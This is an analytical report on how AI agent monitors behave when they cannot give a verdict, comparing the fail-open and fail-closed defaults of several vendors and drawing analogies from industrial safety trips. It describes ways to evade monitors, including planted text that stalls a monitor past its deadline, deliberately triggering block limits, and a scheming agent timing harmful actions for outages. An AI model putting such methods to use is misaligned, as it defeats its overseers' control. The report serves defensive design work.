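An operator might try to thwart both attackers by making the default random, so that when the monitor gives no verdict, the software allows the action with probability *q* and blocks it otherwise. The expected cost is then €5,000 × *q* for each stalled theft and €2 × (1 − *q*) for each stalled honest payment. Raising *q* from 0 to 1% adds €50 to the expected cost of a stalled theft and saves 2 cents on a stalled honest payment.

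Randomising can help only by discouraging attackers. If they behave the same way whatever *q* is, both costs change linearly with *q*, so the cheapest choice is always to allow every unchecked payment or block every one. Randomising doesn't help against accidents either. Van Binsbergen and Marx write that it adds no value when a decision-maker is "playing against nature".

In the inspection game, a standard example, an employer pays a worker a wage unless an inspection catches the worker shirking. If the wage is €100 and the effort of working costs the worker the equivalent of €20, the employer needs to inspect only 20% of the time to ensure that the worker gains nothing on average by shirking. Random inspections work here because a worker who is caught loses the wage.

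Some thieves could lose about as much as they stand to steal. A supplier with a €5,000 contract would gain nothing on average from a stalled invoice if the software allowed fewer than half of stalled invoices and the supplier lost the contract after every failed attempt. The company could then allow almost half of its unchecked payments, which would nearly halve the damage from sabotage. But it would have to distinguish failed attempts from ordinary timeouts.

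An outside attacker who plants text on a web page loses little by failing and can try again. If the software allows half of all unchecked payments at random, an attacker who makes five attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success.

A coin toss would also hurt honest tasks that take many steps. In Zhou and colleagues' checkout, the monitor failed to answer ten times. If the software had tossed a coin each time and the agent had given up at the first block, the purchase would have had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of going through. A thief who needs only one unchecked payment would succeed half the time. Allowing retries would improve the odds for both the honest task and the thief.

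Research on detectors does find benefits from randomising, although the choice there is among detection rules, not between failing open and failing closed. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models an attacker who weighs the reward from an attack against the penalty for being detected. It finds that the defender must randomise, and should do so among a few simple rules, each of which flags behaviour that would bring an attacker more than a certain reward.

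In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý, Kessl and Pevný measured how much randomising the threshold helps a defender, using performance data from a real intrusion detection system. In one of their examples, an attacker guessing passwords chooses how many to try per second. The attacker can stay just below a fixed threshold, but has to guess more slowly to be reasonably safe if the threshold is random. When the defender committed to the probabilities in advance and the attacker knew them, randomising cut the defender's costs by 5% to 20% compared with the best fixed threshold, with an average of 15%. When both sides chose at the same time, the average was 9%.

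These savings came from attackers choosing weaker attacks. The purchasing company could get a similar effect by blocking unchecked payments above a randomly chosen amount, which might persuade a thief to ask for less. A coin toss between allowing and blocking every payment gives the thief no reason to ask for less. Even a saving of 15% is small when one kind of error costs 2,500 times as much as the other.

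### Does the attacker win either way?

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the shopping test that "the attacker wins regardless of which failure mode the defender chooses". This is true if the operator applies one rule to every action and success by any attacker counts as a win.

The claim is weaker when applied to a particular attacker, since failing closed frustrates the thief and failing open frustrates the saboteur. Zhou and colleagues' formal definition of success partly hides this difference. Their attacker succeeds by wasting the monitor's computing time, even if the monitor eventually blocks the action, so the default hardly matters by that measure.

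The claim also leaves out how much the attacker gains. In the example above, if the company blocks unchecked payments and allows unchecked page reading, a stall costs it €2 per payment or at most €1 per page, and the thief no longer gets €5,000. *AuthGuard-R* makes a similar distinction for robots. When a check fails, it blocks ordinary actions but still allows a few emergency ones, such as stopping or returning to a marked safe position.

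The €1 figure for reading a page may be far too low, because the page can influence what the agent does next. Its text could lead the agent to propose a payment and also stall the check on that payment. The figure is reasonable only if the system blocks any later costly action that has not received a verdict.

Dritsoula and colleagues criticise a similar pessimism in earlier work on detectors, which assumed that the attacker wants whatever hurts the defender. Defences built on that assumption perform worse against attackers with ordinary motives, such as money. A company that expects thieves and has few determined enemies would prepare for the wrong one if it gave both kinds of attacker equal weight.

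Simulated and practical tests of intrusion response also suggest that extreme rules do badly. In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), a defender that reacted to every alert blocked nearly all traffic, because ordinary users also set off alerts. A rule based on Snort, a widely used intrusion detection program, blocked too little to stop the intruder. A strategy calculated with game theory did better, although it still blocked some legitimate users. These defenders responded to suspicion rather than to a missing verdict, but they faced the same tradeoff between stopping an attacker and serving everyone else.

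### When the agent is the adversary

An agent with harmful goals of its own could exploit a monitor's outage without causing it. If the system fails open, the agent can behave well while the monitor works and save its harmful actions for outages. An action taken during an outage could then be very likely to do harm, even though almost all of the agent's actions might be harmless. Neither fraud rates for ordinary payments nor the agent's good record under monitoring would be a guide to that probability. Failing closed removes this opportunity and gives the agent little in return, because it can already stop working whenever it wants. The case for failing closed is therefore stronger against such an agent than against an outsider, at least for actions that could do serious harm and can safely wait.

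## What do deployed agent monitors do when they suspect something or cannot answer?

Vendors have chosen opposite defaults for when a monitor doesn't answer. An agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio goes ahead with an action if the monitor doesn't answer within a second, whereas Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, don't run the action if the monitor returns no verdict. In early December 2026, the vendors' documentation described the three systems as follows.

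| | Copilot Studio | Claude Code (auto mode) | Codex (Auto-review) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions checked | Every tool call | Most commands and network use, but not reads or most edits inside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and some other risky tool calls |
| What the monitor sees | User's messages, earlier tool results, the proposed call | User's messages and tool calls, without the results | User's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and results |
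| After a block | The agent stops and informs the user | The agent looks for another way | The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user |
| No verdict | Action runs | Action doesn't run | Action doesn't run |
| Who learns of it | Administrators, through logs | The user gets a notice of ordinary blocks, but not of every missing verdict | The user sees a status such as "Denied" or "Timed out" |

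### Copilot Studio: one second, then approval

Companies that build agents with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can connect them to an outside monitor, which can be Microsoft Defender, another vendor's product or the company's own software. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, the agent calls the monitor before each tool use, and the monitor replies with "allow" or "block" and may add a reason. If no reply arrives within one second, the agent proceeds as if the monitor had answered "allow". Microsoft announced the same rule when it released a preview of the feature in September 2025.

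Microsoft's one-second deadline is short for a reasoning monitor. In Zhou and colleagues' shopping test, the monitor took an average of 1.28 seconds per check on the clean site, so a typical check would have missed the deadline even without an attack. Other hardware might be faster, but a customer who wants verdicts in time probably has to use rules or a small classifier. The customer's monitor also receives the results of earlier tool calls, so text planted on a supplier's web page can reach it. If that text doubled the working time of a monitor that normally answers in half a second, the monitor would miss the deadline.

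A monitor can return an error instead of a verdict, for example because a required field is missing. Microsoft documents the format of that error but not what the agent does next.

When the monitor blocks an action, the user finds out immediately. Copilot Studio also logs every exchange with the monitor, which should let administrators find the checks that timed out, but at the purchasing company they would find them after the payment had gone through.

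### Claude Code: block, then try another way

Claude Code's auto mode uses the monitor that combines a quick filter with a slower reasoning pass. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so how it handles failures now affects many people who never chose it.

Much of the agent's work never reaches this monitor. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the software applies the user's own rules first, then allows reads and most edits inside the project folder, and sends everything else to the monitor. Anthropic exempts those edits because people can review them through version control. The exemption also makes failing closed less disruptive, since an agent without a working monitor can still read files and make those edits. By contrast, a Copilot Studio agent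 that failed closed would be unable to use any tool until its monitor recovered.

The filter answers with a single token, so planted text can't make it produce a long analysis. The 0.4% false positive rate for the two passes together comes from 10,000 real actions. The 17% miss rate is much less certain because it comes from 52 cases. Even if those were a random sample of overreaching actions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

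Later tests on other cases gave lower miss rates. Anthropic reports that the monitor blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands in one study. Apollo Research, a safety company, built attacks to find the monitor's weak points, and improvements reduced the share of attacks it missed from 12% to 7%. All these tests measured how often harmful actions got through. Anthropic reports no test in which someone tried to make the monitor block harmless actions.

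After a block, the agent gets an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the refusal. Anthropic calls this "deny-and-continue" and argues that it makes false alarms tolerable, because the agent usually only has to retry, when a false alarm could otherwise have ended a long session. The agent originally received the monitor's reason as well, but since version 2.1.208 most sessions return only the fixed phrase "Blocked by classifier". Withholding the reason gives an honest agent less help in finding a safer path, but it also reveals less to a hostile agent about what the monitor will accept.

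When Claude Code's monitor blocks an action, the user sees a notice and can retry the action with manual approval. According to Anthropic, the monitor may also give no verdict, either because its reply doesn't parse or because a separate safety check refuses its request to the model. Claude Code then denies the action without showing a notice or adding the action to the list of recent denials. If the request to the monitor fails for another reason, such as a temporary fault, the user sees a message that auto mode "cannot determine the safety" of the action, which suggests that the action doesn't run then either.

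Refusals by the separate safety check also don't count towards the limit on repeated blocks. Someone who could provoke them might stop an agent's actions without the usual notice and without Claude Code calling in a person. This is an inference from the documentation, and no such attack seems to be public. It would be harder than the attack on TomWikiAssist, because planted text reaches this monitor only if the agent copies it into a tool call.

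Claude Code does let unreviewed material through in one case. When an agent delegates work to a second agent, the monitor reviews the second agent's full history when it finishes. If the safety check blocks that review, Claude Code still hands over the results, with a warning to treat them as untrusted. Less depends on this final review because the monitor has already checked the second agent's individual actions.

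### Limits on repeated blocks

If the monitor blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user to approve actions. Users can't change these limits. An allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the total.

If false alarms were random, they would almost never reach the limit. At a rate of 0.4%, a harmless session would need about 5,000 checked actions to collect twenty blocks, and the chance of any three given actions all being blocked would be about 1 in 16 million. At the quick filter's own rate of 8.5%, twenty blocks would take only about 235 actions. In practice, false alarms cluster, because an agent that has just been refused often tries something similar. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the monitor lacks information about the user's systems.

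An attacker could also trigger the limit deliberately, using text that leads the agent to propose three actions in a row that the monitor blocks, although Anthropic doesn't discuss this. A saboteur could use this to stop the agent until someone answers the prompt. A thief might want the prompt itself, because a person then makes the next decision, and users approve 97% of such prompts.

Anthropic originally wrote that an unattended run in auto mode would end on reaching the limit, so three blocks could have stopped an overnight run. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. A saboteur can now do less damage by triggering three blocks, but an agent attempting a harmful action can keep trying.

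If each harmful attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the monitor, an agent stopped after three attempts would get at least one through 43% of the time, and an agent that made twenty attempts would do so 98% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a monitor that has blocked an action will probably block a close copy of it. Still, ending the run protected against a persistent agent by limiting its attempts, which the new rule doesn't do.

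### Codex: a separate status for timeouts

Codex runs inside a sandbox, in which the operating system limits where the agent can write and whether it can use the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that decides, in place of a person, whether to approve requests to go beyond those limits. Work inside the sandbox continues without review.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. If the reviewer had been unavailable, about 93% of the actions could still have gone ahead. The proportions would be different for a purchasing agent, because its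 job is to place orders and pay suppliers, and those actions need review.

Codex's reviewer sees tool results, which Anthropic withholds from its monitor. The reviewer can therefore tell where a name or an account number came from, but text planted in a file or web page can also reach it. It can also run its own read-only checks. When Anthropic showed its monitor both the tool results and the agent's messages, the monitor became worse at catching overreaching actions.

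OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* is unusually specific about failures. Codex blocks the action if it can't assemble the reviewer's prompt, the review session fails, or the reply doesn't parse. A timeout also blocks the action, but Codex reports it separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. That message is accurate and may keep an agent from abandoning a harmless task, but it could also encourage the agent to try again while the cause of the delay remains, as the blocked agent probably did in Zhou and colleagues' shopping test.

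OpenAI's Codex also limits repeated denials by ending the agent's current turn (its work on the user's latest request) after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. Trębacz and colleagues explain that this makes the agent less likely to game the reviewer. An attacker could end the turn too, by deliberately triggering enough denials to reach the limit.

A user who disagrees with a denial can approve one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer along with the approval, but the reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

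On constructed test cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. In a comparison Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, planted instructions succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against Codex with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% with neither sandbox nor reviewer. They succeeded in none of 720 attempts against each Claude model in auto mode, but they rarely worked on Claude even with the checks switched off (0.09%), so the result is weak evidence of how well Anthropic's monitor works. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures.

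OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes fixed network rules that the company uses internally alongside its reviewer. The rules allow expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval only for unfamiliar ones. Applying them doesn't involve generating an analysis, so planted text can't prolong the check.

### Gateways that leave the choice to the customer

Some guardrail products let the customer choose what happens when a check can't finish. API7, a much smaller company than the three above, makes AISIX, a gateway that checks traffic between an application and an AI model. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* describes a `fail_open` setting that normally controls this.

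A related setting covers answers that are too long to check. When a model sends its answer piece by piece, the gateway can hold the text until the check has run. By default, it holds up to 262,144 bytes and blocks longer answers. Customers can have it release longer answers instead, but API7 recommends this only where availability matters more than strict enforcement.

The switch doesn't apply in every case. If a check is holding back a streamed answer and the gateway can't read any of it, the gateway refuses the answer whatever the customer chose. Files that users upload pass through without any check, even if the customer has set the gateway to fail closed. The usage log doesn't mark these files as unchecked, so a customer could easily believe that the switch covers them.

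AISIX's default setting could also prolong a false-alarm attack. Many agents resend the whole conversation with each request, and the gateway checks all of it by default. One old message that matches a rule will then block every later request in that session, much as the string on Wikipedia made each of TomWikiAssist's runs fail. Customers can limit the check to the latest turn, but the gateway still forwards the older messages to the model, so customers need to be sure that it checked those messages properly the first time.

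AISIX has a trial mode for customers who don't know how often their checks fail. It lets everything through and records what it would have blocked, including whether a rule matched or a check timed out. A few weeks of these records would show how often checks fail by accident, but not how often they would fail once an attacker learns the default response to a failed check.

### How an early check can disable a later one

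Much fail-open behaviour comes from ordinary error handling and doesn't appear in any setting. Weng and colleagues (October 2026) examined 496 places where 40 agents call a model. For each one, an AI system that couldn't see the code worked out what the program should guarantee. The researchers compared these requirements with what the code did, and human reviewers checked the results. In 130 of 2,699 cases, the code permitted what the requirement ruled out, which the study calls "conflicting". Fail-open handling caused 57 of these (44%).

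The 44% is a share of the worst mismatches and is weak evidence of how many agents an attacker could exploit. Weng and colleagues found 146 cases of fail-open handling, but only 23 were on a path where a bad reply from the model could do harm. Correcting the fail-open handling would have narrowed the attack in one of those 23 cases and stopped it in none. These counts may understate the danger from stall attacks, because Weng and colleagues traced what happens after a harmful reply, and a stalled monitor may give no reply.

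The optional policy check in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, returns an approval when it hits an error. This can defeat two later guards that should block on an error, because they receive the same result whether the check timed out or the model read the action and approved it.

Adding more guards of this kind wouldn't help. If the policy check fails on one action in a hundred, every later guard receives that action marked as approved, so an attacker who can stall the policy check doesn't need to attack the others.

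The remedy is to keep "no verdict" separate from "allow" until the software makes its final decision. Codex does this with its timeout status, and AISIX returns one message when a check couldn't run and another when a rule matched. Weng and colleagues recommend that software report an unreadable reply as a failure and never treat it as ordinary text.

The researchers report no fix for the Gemini CLI policy check. They sent developers patches for 38 faults that they had triggered in tests, but they had screened out faults that need a non-default setting. The policy check is off by default, so its fault was probably not among the 38.

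Elsewhere, Gemini CLI fails closed. Google's *Policy engine* describes a separate set of fixed rules, some of which require the user's approval. When no user is present, the software denies any action that needs approval. According to the same document, rules placed in a project's own folder currently have no effect, so a blocking rule there gives no protection.

A single check can fail open in some cases and closed in others. STORM, which writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No". STORM approves the topic if the model refuses to answer or starts its reply with a lower-case "no", but rejects it if the request crashes. A developer who tested the check by cutting the connection would conclude that it fails closed, although planted text that provokes a refusal would get through.

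### The vendors' reasons

Vendors explain how they handle blocks more fully than how they handle missing verdicts. Anthropic and OpenAI return blocks to the agent because both want agents to work for long periods without interrupting anyone, and both say that constant prompts drive users to switch the checks off. Their reason for failing closed is largely implicit. Both monitors stand in for a person's approval, so an action has not been approved if the monitor doesn't answer.

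Microsoft gives no specific reason for allowing an action when the monitor hasn't answered within one second. In its announcement, Microsoft promises oversight "without compromising performance" and a smooth experience for users, which fits the rule. Another reason may be that every tool call waits for the monitor, which another company may run. If the system failed closed, an outage at that company could halt all the customer's agents.

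None of these explanations deals with an outsider who makes the monitor fail on purpose. OpenAI's limit on denials comes closest, but it targets an agent that tries to outwit the reviewer.

There seems to be no survey of how many agent products document their default. Of these three companies, Microsoft and OpenAI state what happens after a timeout, and Anthropic states what happens after a refusal or an unreadable reply. Documentation can also be outdated or wrong. Anthropic's older description of unattended runs is still online but no longer matches the current rule. Weng and colleagues found that the documentation for Codewhale, a coding agent, calls a feature "sandboxed" although it runs the model's code without a sandbox.

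Operators can test whether their system fails open or closed. To confirm faults in monitoring software, Liao placed a harmless marker that the monitor should catch in the suspect part of the request, then checked whether the monitor saw it and whether the software acted on it. The purchasing company could adapt this by having the agent try to pay one cent to the company's own account, once with the monitor disconnected, once with the monitor delayed beyond its time limit, and once with an unreadable reply in place of a verdict. If the payment arrives, the system fails open in that case.

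## How do process plants decide when to shut down and when to bypass a trip?

Chemical plants, refineries and power stations have automatic systems that stop a process before it becomes dangerous. Engineers call such a stop a trip, or a spurious trip if there was no danger. Most of these systems fail closed, because most processes have a safe state in which the plant can stay without causing harm, for example with the valves shut and the heaters off. But a plant that trips too often loses money, and its operators may start bypassing the protection. Engineers therefore limit spurious trips as well as missed ones, and have rules for running a plant while part of its protection is out of action.

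### Sensor, logic and valve

Engineers divide a plant's protection into safety instrumented functions, each of which guards against one danger. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives the example of a pipeline that can withstand 139 bar upstream but only 48 bar downstream. Three sensors measure the pressure. If at least two read 48 bar, a small computer called a logic solver closes two shutdown valves. The valves sit one behind the other, so either can stop the flow.

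In an agent system, the monitor corresponds to the sensors and logic solver, and the software that executes or withholds the action corresponds to the valve. In the browser agent Skyvern, the clicking code never read the monitor's denial, as if the logic solver were not wired to the valve.

Each part can fail in two ways. *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*, a guide from the engineering consultancy Kenexis, gives the example of a shutdown valve held open by compressed air. If the air line breaks, the valve closes and the plant trips unnecessarily, which engineers call a safe failure. If the valve jams open, it can't close when the plant needs it to, which is a dangerous failure. Dangerous failures can stay hidden for months, so plants test their safety functions on a schedule.

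The wiring usually fails closed too. The trip circuit carries a current during normal operation, and the plant trips when the current stops, whether a sensor opened the circuit or someone cut the cable.

The term "safe failure" can mislead. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that a spurious activation may itself create a hazard, as when an airbag inflates while someone is driving. In a plant, a valve at the outlet of a vessel could also create a hazard by closing without warning.

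### Choosing the trip setting

The trip setting has to lie between the values that occur in normal operation and the value at which harm begins. *Reactor Trip System (RTS) Instrumentation* (2004), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's model operating rules for reactors, explains how engineers choose the setting. They start from the safety limit, which the plant must never exceed. Safety analysis then gives a more cautious value, the analytical limit, at which protection must begin to keep the plant within the safety limit. The actual setting is more cautious still, to allow for calibration errors, sensor drift between tests, and the effect of an accident's heat on the instruments.

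The current model rules for Westinghouse reactors, which include the NRC's *FQ(Z) (RAOC-W(Z) Methodology)*, give example settings. The cooling water is normally at about 2,235 pounds per square inch (psi). The high-pressure trip acts at 2,385 psi, and the safety limit is about 2,735 psi. That leaves 150 psi for harmless fluctuations and 350 psi for everything that might go wrong between the trip signal and the end of the pressure rise. If a test finds that the setting has drifted above 2,396 psi, the plant must treat that sensor channel as faulty.

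Trip settings can also change while the plant is running. *FQ(Z)* limits how concentrated the heat may be at any point in the core. If a measurement is 3% over the limit, operators must reduce the reactor's power by at least 3% within 15 minutes and lower the settings of two power-related trips by at least 3% within 72 hours. The reactor keeps running in a degraded mode, with less power and less room for error.

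Engineers can also filter out brief noise by requiring a high reading to last a second or two before it causes a trip. This delay uses up part of the safety margin. Suppose the pressure in Ye's pipeline could rise by 0.5 bar per second, the valves took 6 seconds to close, and the logic waited 2 seconds to confirm the reading. The pressure could rise by 4 bar before the flow stopped, so the trip would have to be set at 44 bar or lower to protect a pipe that can withstand 48. Each extra second of confirmation would lower that limit by another 0.5 bar, bringing it closer to normal operating pressure, which could cause new spurious trips.

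An agent's monitor has an advantage here. A payment can wait for the verdict, but rising pressure doesn't wait for the logic solver.

### A maximum rate of spurious trips

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry, requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each function. According to Ye, engineers often overlook this requirement. They focus on the probability that a function will fail when needed, and the standard gives no formulas for the spurious trip rate.

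Ye gives three reasons for the limit, two of which concern safety. The most obvious is lost production. The second is that people have to investigate each trip and restart the process, and they can make dangerous mistakes while doing so. The third is that operators stop trusting a function that keeps tripping for no reason, and they may bypass it temporarily or permanently. Lundteigen and Rausand add that stopping and starting stresses the equipment.

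A specified maximum is a design requirement, unlike a published measurement such as the false positive rate that Anthropic reports for its monitor. If engineers calculate that a safety function will exceed its maximum, they have to change the design.

The formulas that follow cover only trips caused by faulty components. Lundteigen and Rausand also describe false demands, in which a working sensor responds to something that isn't a real hazard. A fire detector may mistake reflected sunlight for a fire, or correctly detect a flame from a welder's torch. They count these trips separately and add them to the total. A false-alarm attack on an agent's monitor resembles a false demand because the monitor hasn't broken down, so component failure rates can't predict how often such an attack will succeed.

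### How voting works

A plant with one pressure sensor trips whenever that sensor fails in the safe direction. With more sensors, the plant can use voting, which means it trips only if at least M out of N sensors signal a trip. Either sensor can trip the plant in a one-out-of-two arrangement, while a two-out-of-three arrangement requires signals from at least two sensors.

Ye's formulas give the rate of spurious trips for each arrangement. Let *L* be the rate at which one sensor signals a trip by mistake, *D* the time to repair it, and *b* the share of these mistakes that affect all the sensors together. A mistake that affects all the sensors is called a common-cause failure, and a power supply that feeds all three sensors could produce one.

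- One sensor: *L*
- One out of two: 2*L*
- Two out of three: 6(1 − *b*)²*L*²*D* + *bL*

The last formula can be derived by first leaving common causes aside. One of the three sensors then fails at a rate of 3*L*, which doesn't trip the plant because one vote isn't enough. While technicians repair that sensor, each of the other two has a probability of about *LD* of failing, so the chance that one of them fails is about 2*LD*. Multiplying 3*L* by 2*LD* gives 6*L*²*D*. The factor (1 − *b*)² restricts this to independent failures, and *bL* adds the common-cause failures, which trip the plant immediately.

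Suppose each sensor gives a false trip signal once in 20 years, so *L* is 0.05 a year. Let *b* be 0.1 and *D* be 24 hours, or 0.00274 years. One sensor causes 0.05 spurious trips a year, and a one-out-of-two arrangement causes 0.10. For two out of three, the independent part is 6 × 0.81 × 0.0025 × 0.00274, or about 0.00003 a year, and the common-cause part is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. The total is about 0.005 a year, or one spurious trip in 200 years.

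Common causes make up more than 99% of that total, so halving the share of common-cause failures would halve the spurious trips, while repairing sensors in 12 hours instead of 24 would make almost no difference. Ye notes that engineers can often drop the independent part and use *bL* alone.

This shortcut works only if someone notices the first faulty sensor. If that sensor kept signaling a trip for six months before it was repaired, the independent part would grow to about 0.006 a year, more than the common-cause part. A voting system therefore needs an alarm that alerts staff when one sensor disagrees with the others.

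Voting also changes how often the plant misses a real danger. Kenexis's example probabilities are consistent with a calculation that leaves out common-cause failures. The last column below uses Ye's formulas for missed trips to add a 10% common-cause share.

| Arrangement | Spurious trips per year | Chance of missing a real danger, without common causes | With 10% common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
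| One sensor | 0.05 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| One out of two | 0.10 | 0.14% | 0.45% |
| Two out of two | 0.005 | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Two out of three | 0.005 | 0.43% | 0.68% |

A one-out-of-two system trips when either sensor detects danger, so it rarely misses a danger but has twice as many false trips as a single sensor. A two-out-of-two system trips only when both sensors detect danger, which reduces false trips but lets one jammed sensor prevent a necessary trip. A two-out-of-three system misses fewer dangers and has fewer false trips than a single sensor, but it needs two more sensors.

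Leaving out common causes makes voting look far better than it is. In Kenexis' figures, two-out-of-three voting reduces spurious trips about 500-fold compared with a single sensor. If 10% of failures had a common cause, the reduction would be about tenfold. That percentage may also differ between spurious trips and failures to trip. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a stuck valve actuator, which can keep a valve from closing but can't make it close too early.

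They also give a general rule. A system that needs *k* votes out of *n* to trip can tolerate *n* − *k* dangerous failures and *k* − 1 safe ones. These add up to *n* − 1, so with a fixed number of sensors, designers can tolerate more failures of one kind only by tolerating fewer of the other. With four sensors, a system that needs two votes tolerates two dangerous failures and one safe one, while a system that needs three tolerates one dangerous failure and two safe ones.

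Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the total spurious trip rate by adding the rates for the sensors, the logic solver and the valves. In Ye's pipeline, either valve can stop the flow, so the valves form a one-out-of-two arrangement. If each valve closed by mistake once in 50 years, the pair would cause 0.04 spurious trips a year, eight times as many as the three sensors. A company that bought three sensors and left the valves alone would have done better to spend the money on the valves.

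Voting helps only to the extent that failures are independent, and an attacker who can show several monitors the same text may make them fail together.

### When operators know that a sensor is faulty

A voting system can keep running with a faulty sensor, but someone has to decide how to count the missing vote. Operators can set the faulty channel (the sensor and the electronics that process its signal) to "trip", so that it permanently votes to stop the plant, or they can remove it from the vote.

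| Normal arrangement | Faulty channel counts as a vote to trip | Faulty channel removed |
|---|---|---|
| Two out of three | One out of two | Two out of two |
| Two out of four | One out of three | Two out of three |
| One out of two | The plant trips at once | One sensor |

Counting the faulty channel as a vote to trip makes that one sensor fail closed without stopping the plant. In the worked example, this would change the voting rule from two out of three to one out of two and raise the rate of spurious trips from 0.005 to 0.10 a year. Over three days, the chance of a spurious trip would be only about 1 in 1,200. Removing the channel would keep spurious trips rare but raise the chance of missing a real danger from 0.68% to 6.6%.

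For most automatic trips, the NRC's model rules for Westinghouse reactors give operators 72 hours to set a faulty channel so that it counts as a vote to trip. If they don't, they generally have another 6 hours to shut the reactor down, though for some trips they need only reduce power to a level where that protection isn't needed. Plants may remove a channel from the vote for up to 12 hours while they test other channels. They may also calculate some of their own time limits under an approved risk programme.

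The NRC gives reasons for many of these times in its explanation of the rules. Six hours, for example, is long enough to bring a reactor down from full power in an orderly way. A faster shutdown could strain the plant's systems, so the NRC doesn't assume that the quickest shutdown is the safest.

If one of the sensors for high reactor power is faulty, operators must meet extra conditions, because those sensors also show whether power is evenly spread through the core. The operators must either reduce power to 75% or less within 78 hours or check the distribution every 12 hours by another method. In this case, too, the reactor keeps running in a degraded mode with part of its protection missing.

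The rule changes when a single sensor can trip the reactor. During startup, a pair of sensors covers the range between very low and normal power, and either can cause a trip. Setting a faulty one to trip would shut the reactor down, so the NRC doesn't require it. Instead, operators have 24 hours to move out of that range. They can reduce power until more sensitive sensors take over, or increase it to the normal range, where four working sensors protect the reactor.

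Some failures allow no time for repairs. If both of the sensors that measure very low reactor power fail, operators must immediately open the breakers that cut power to the control rod drives. The trip logic has two copies, called trains, and the reactor trips if both are out of service or if the logic loses electrical power.

Three channels are generally enough if only the protection system uses the signal. If the same sensor also helps control the reactor, the NRC expects four, because a single fault could both disturb the reactor and remove one of the votes needed to shut it down. If any two of the four can trigger a shutdown, the system still works after another channel fails. An agent monitored by a second copy of the same model may have a similar weakness, since whatever misleads the agent could also mislead the monitor.

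Time limits involve a tradeoff. In 1983, owners of Westinghouse reactors proposed changes to the rules on testing and out-of-service times. In *Issue 112*, the NRC expected these changes to make the trip system available slightly less often but also to reduce inadvertent trips. The agency accepted the underlying analysis with limitations, even though the risk of a core melt after a failure to trip would rise.

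Operators face the same choice when they test a channel as when one fails. If technicians set one of four channels to trip during a test, one false signal from any of the other three will shut down the reactor. Curtiss-Wright's *RPS Test Box*, a fact sheet for equipment that lets technicians bypass the channel instead, says that the NRC allows the bypass for a limited time because the added risk is very small. The manufacturer benefits from this claim, but the NRC's 12-hour allowance supports it. The US EPR, a newer reactor design, has a fourth channel partly for this purpose. The NRC's *Reactor Trip Instrumentation* says that operators can remove one of the reactor's four divisions for maintenance and still have at least two-out-of-three voting.

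### Rules for a bypass

A plant sometimes has to bypass a working protection. When a technician tests a pressure sensor, the false readings would otherwise count as votes to trip. Some protections would also block startup, because the process hasn't yet reached the conditions they check for. Good procedures allow these bypasses but make them visible, temporary and hard to obtain on impulse.

Someone other than the operator who wants the bypass should approve it, and the approver needs to know what danger the trip guards against. An operator under pressure to restart production is poorly placed to judge whether the protection is necessary. Many plants enforce separate approval with a key or a password.

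Every bypass also needs an end time. The NRC's model rules allow 12 hours for one channel in most cases and 4 hours for a whole logic train. Without a limit, a bypass meant for an afternoon's test can stay in place indefinitely, particularly if the function had been causing spurious trips.

While a trip is bypassed, something else has to provide the protection. The NRC allows a nuclear plant to bypass one logic train for testing only if the other is working. In a chemical plant, the substitute may be a second sensor, or an operator who watches a gauge and can close a valve by hand. An operator is an adequate substitute only if the danger develops slowly enough for them to act in time and they have no other urgent work.

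An alarm or a marker on the control room screens should show that the function is off, and a log should record who bypassed it, why, and until when. Both matter most at shift changes, when the people who know about the bypass leave.

Plants must check that a bypassed function works before returning it to service. Under the NRC's rules, if technicians find a trip setting outside its expected tolerance, they must verify that the channel works before putting it back into service. They must also reset the setting to within a specified range of its nominal value, or declare the channel faulty. Without such checks, a plant could record a bypass as ended while the function remained disabled. The people who can switch off an agent's monitor need similar rules.

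### The explosion at Bayer CropScience

On August 28, 2008, a pressure vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. Two workers died, eight other people were injured, and officials advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, found that operators had bypassed the interlocks that should have prevented the explosion. An interlock is a control that blocks an action until certain conditions hold, much as an agent's monitor blocks a tool call.

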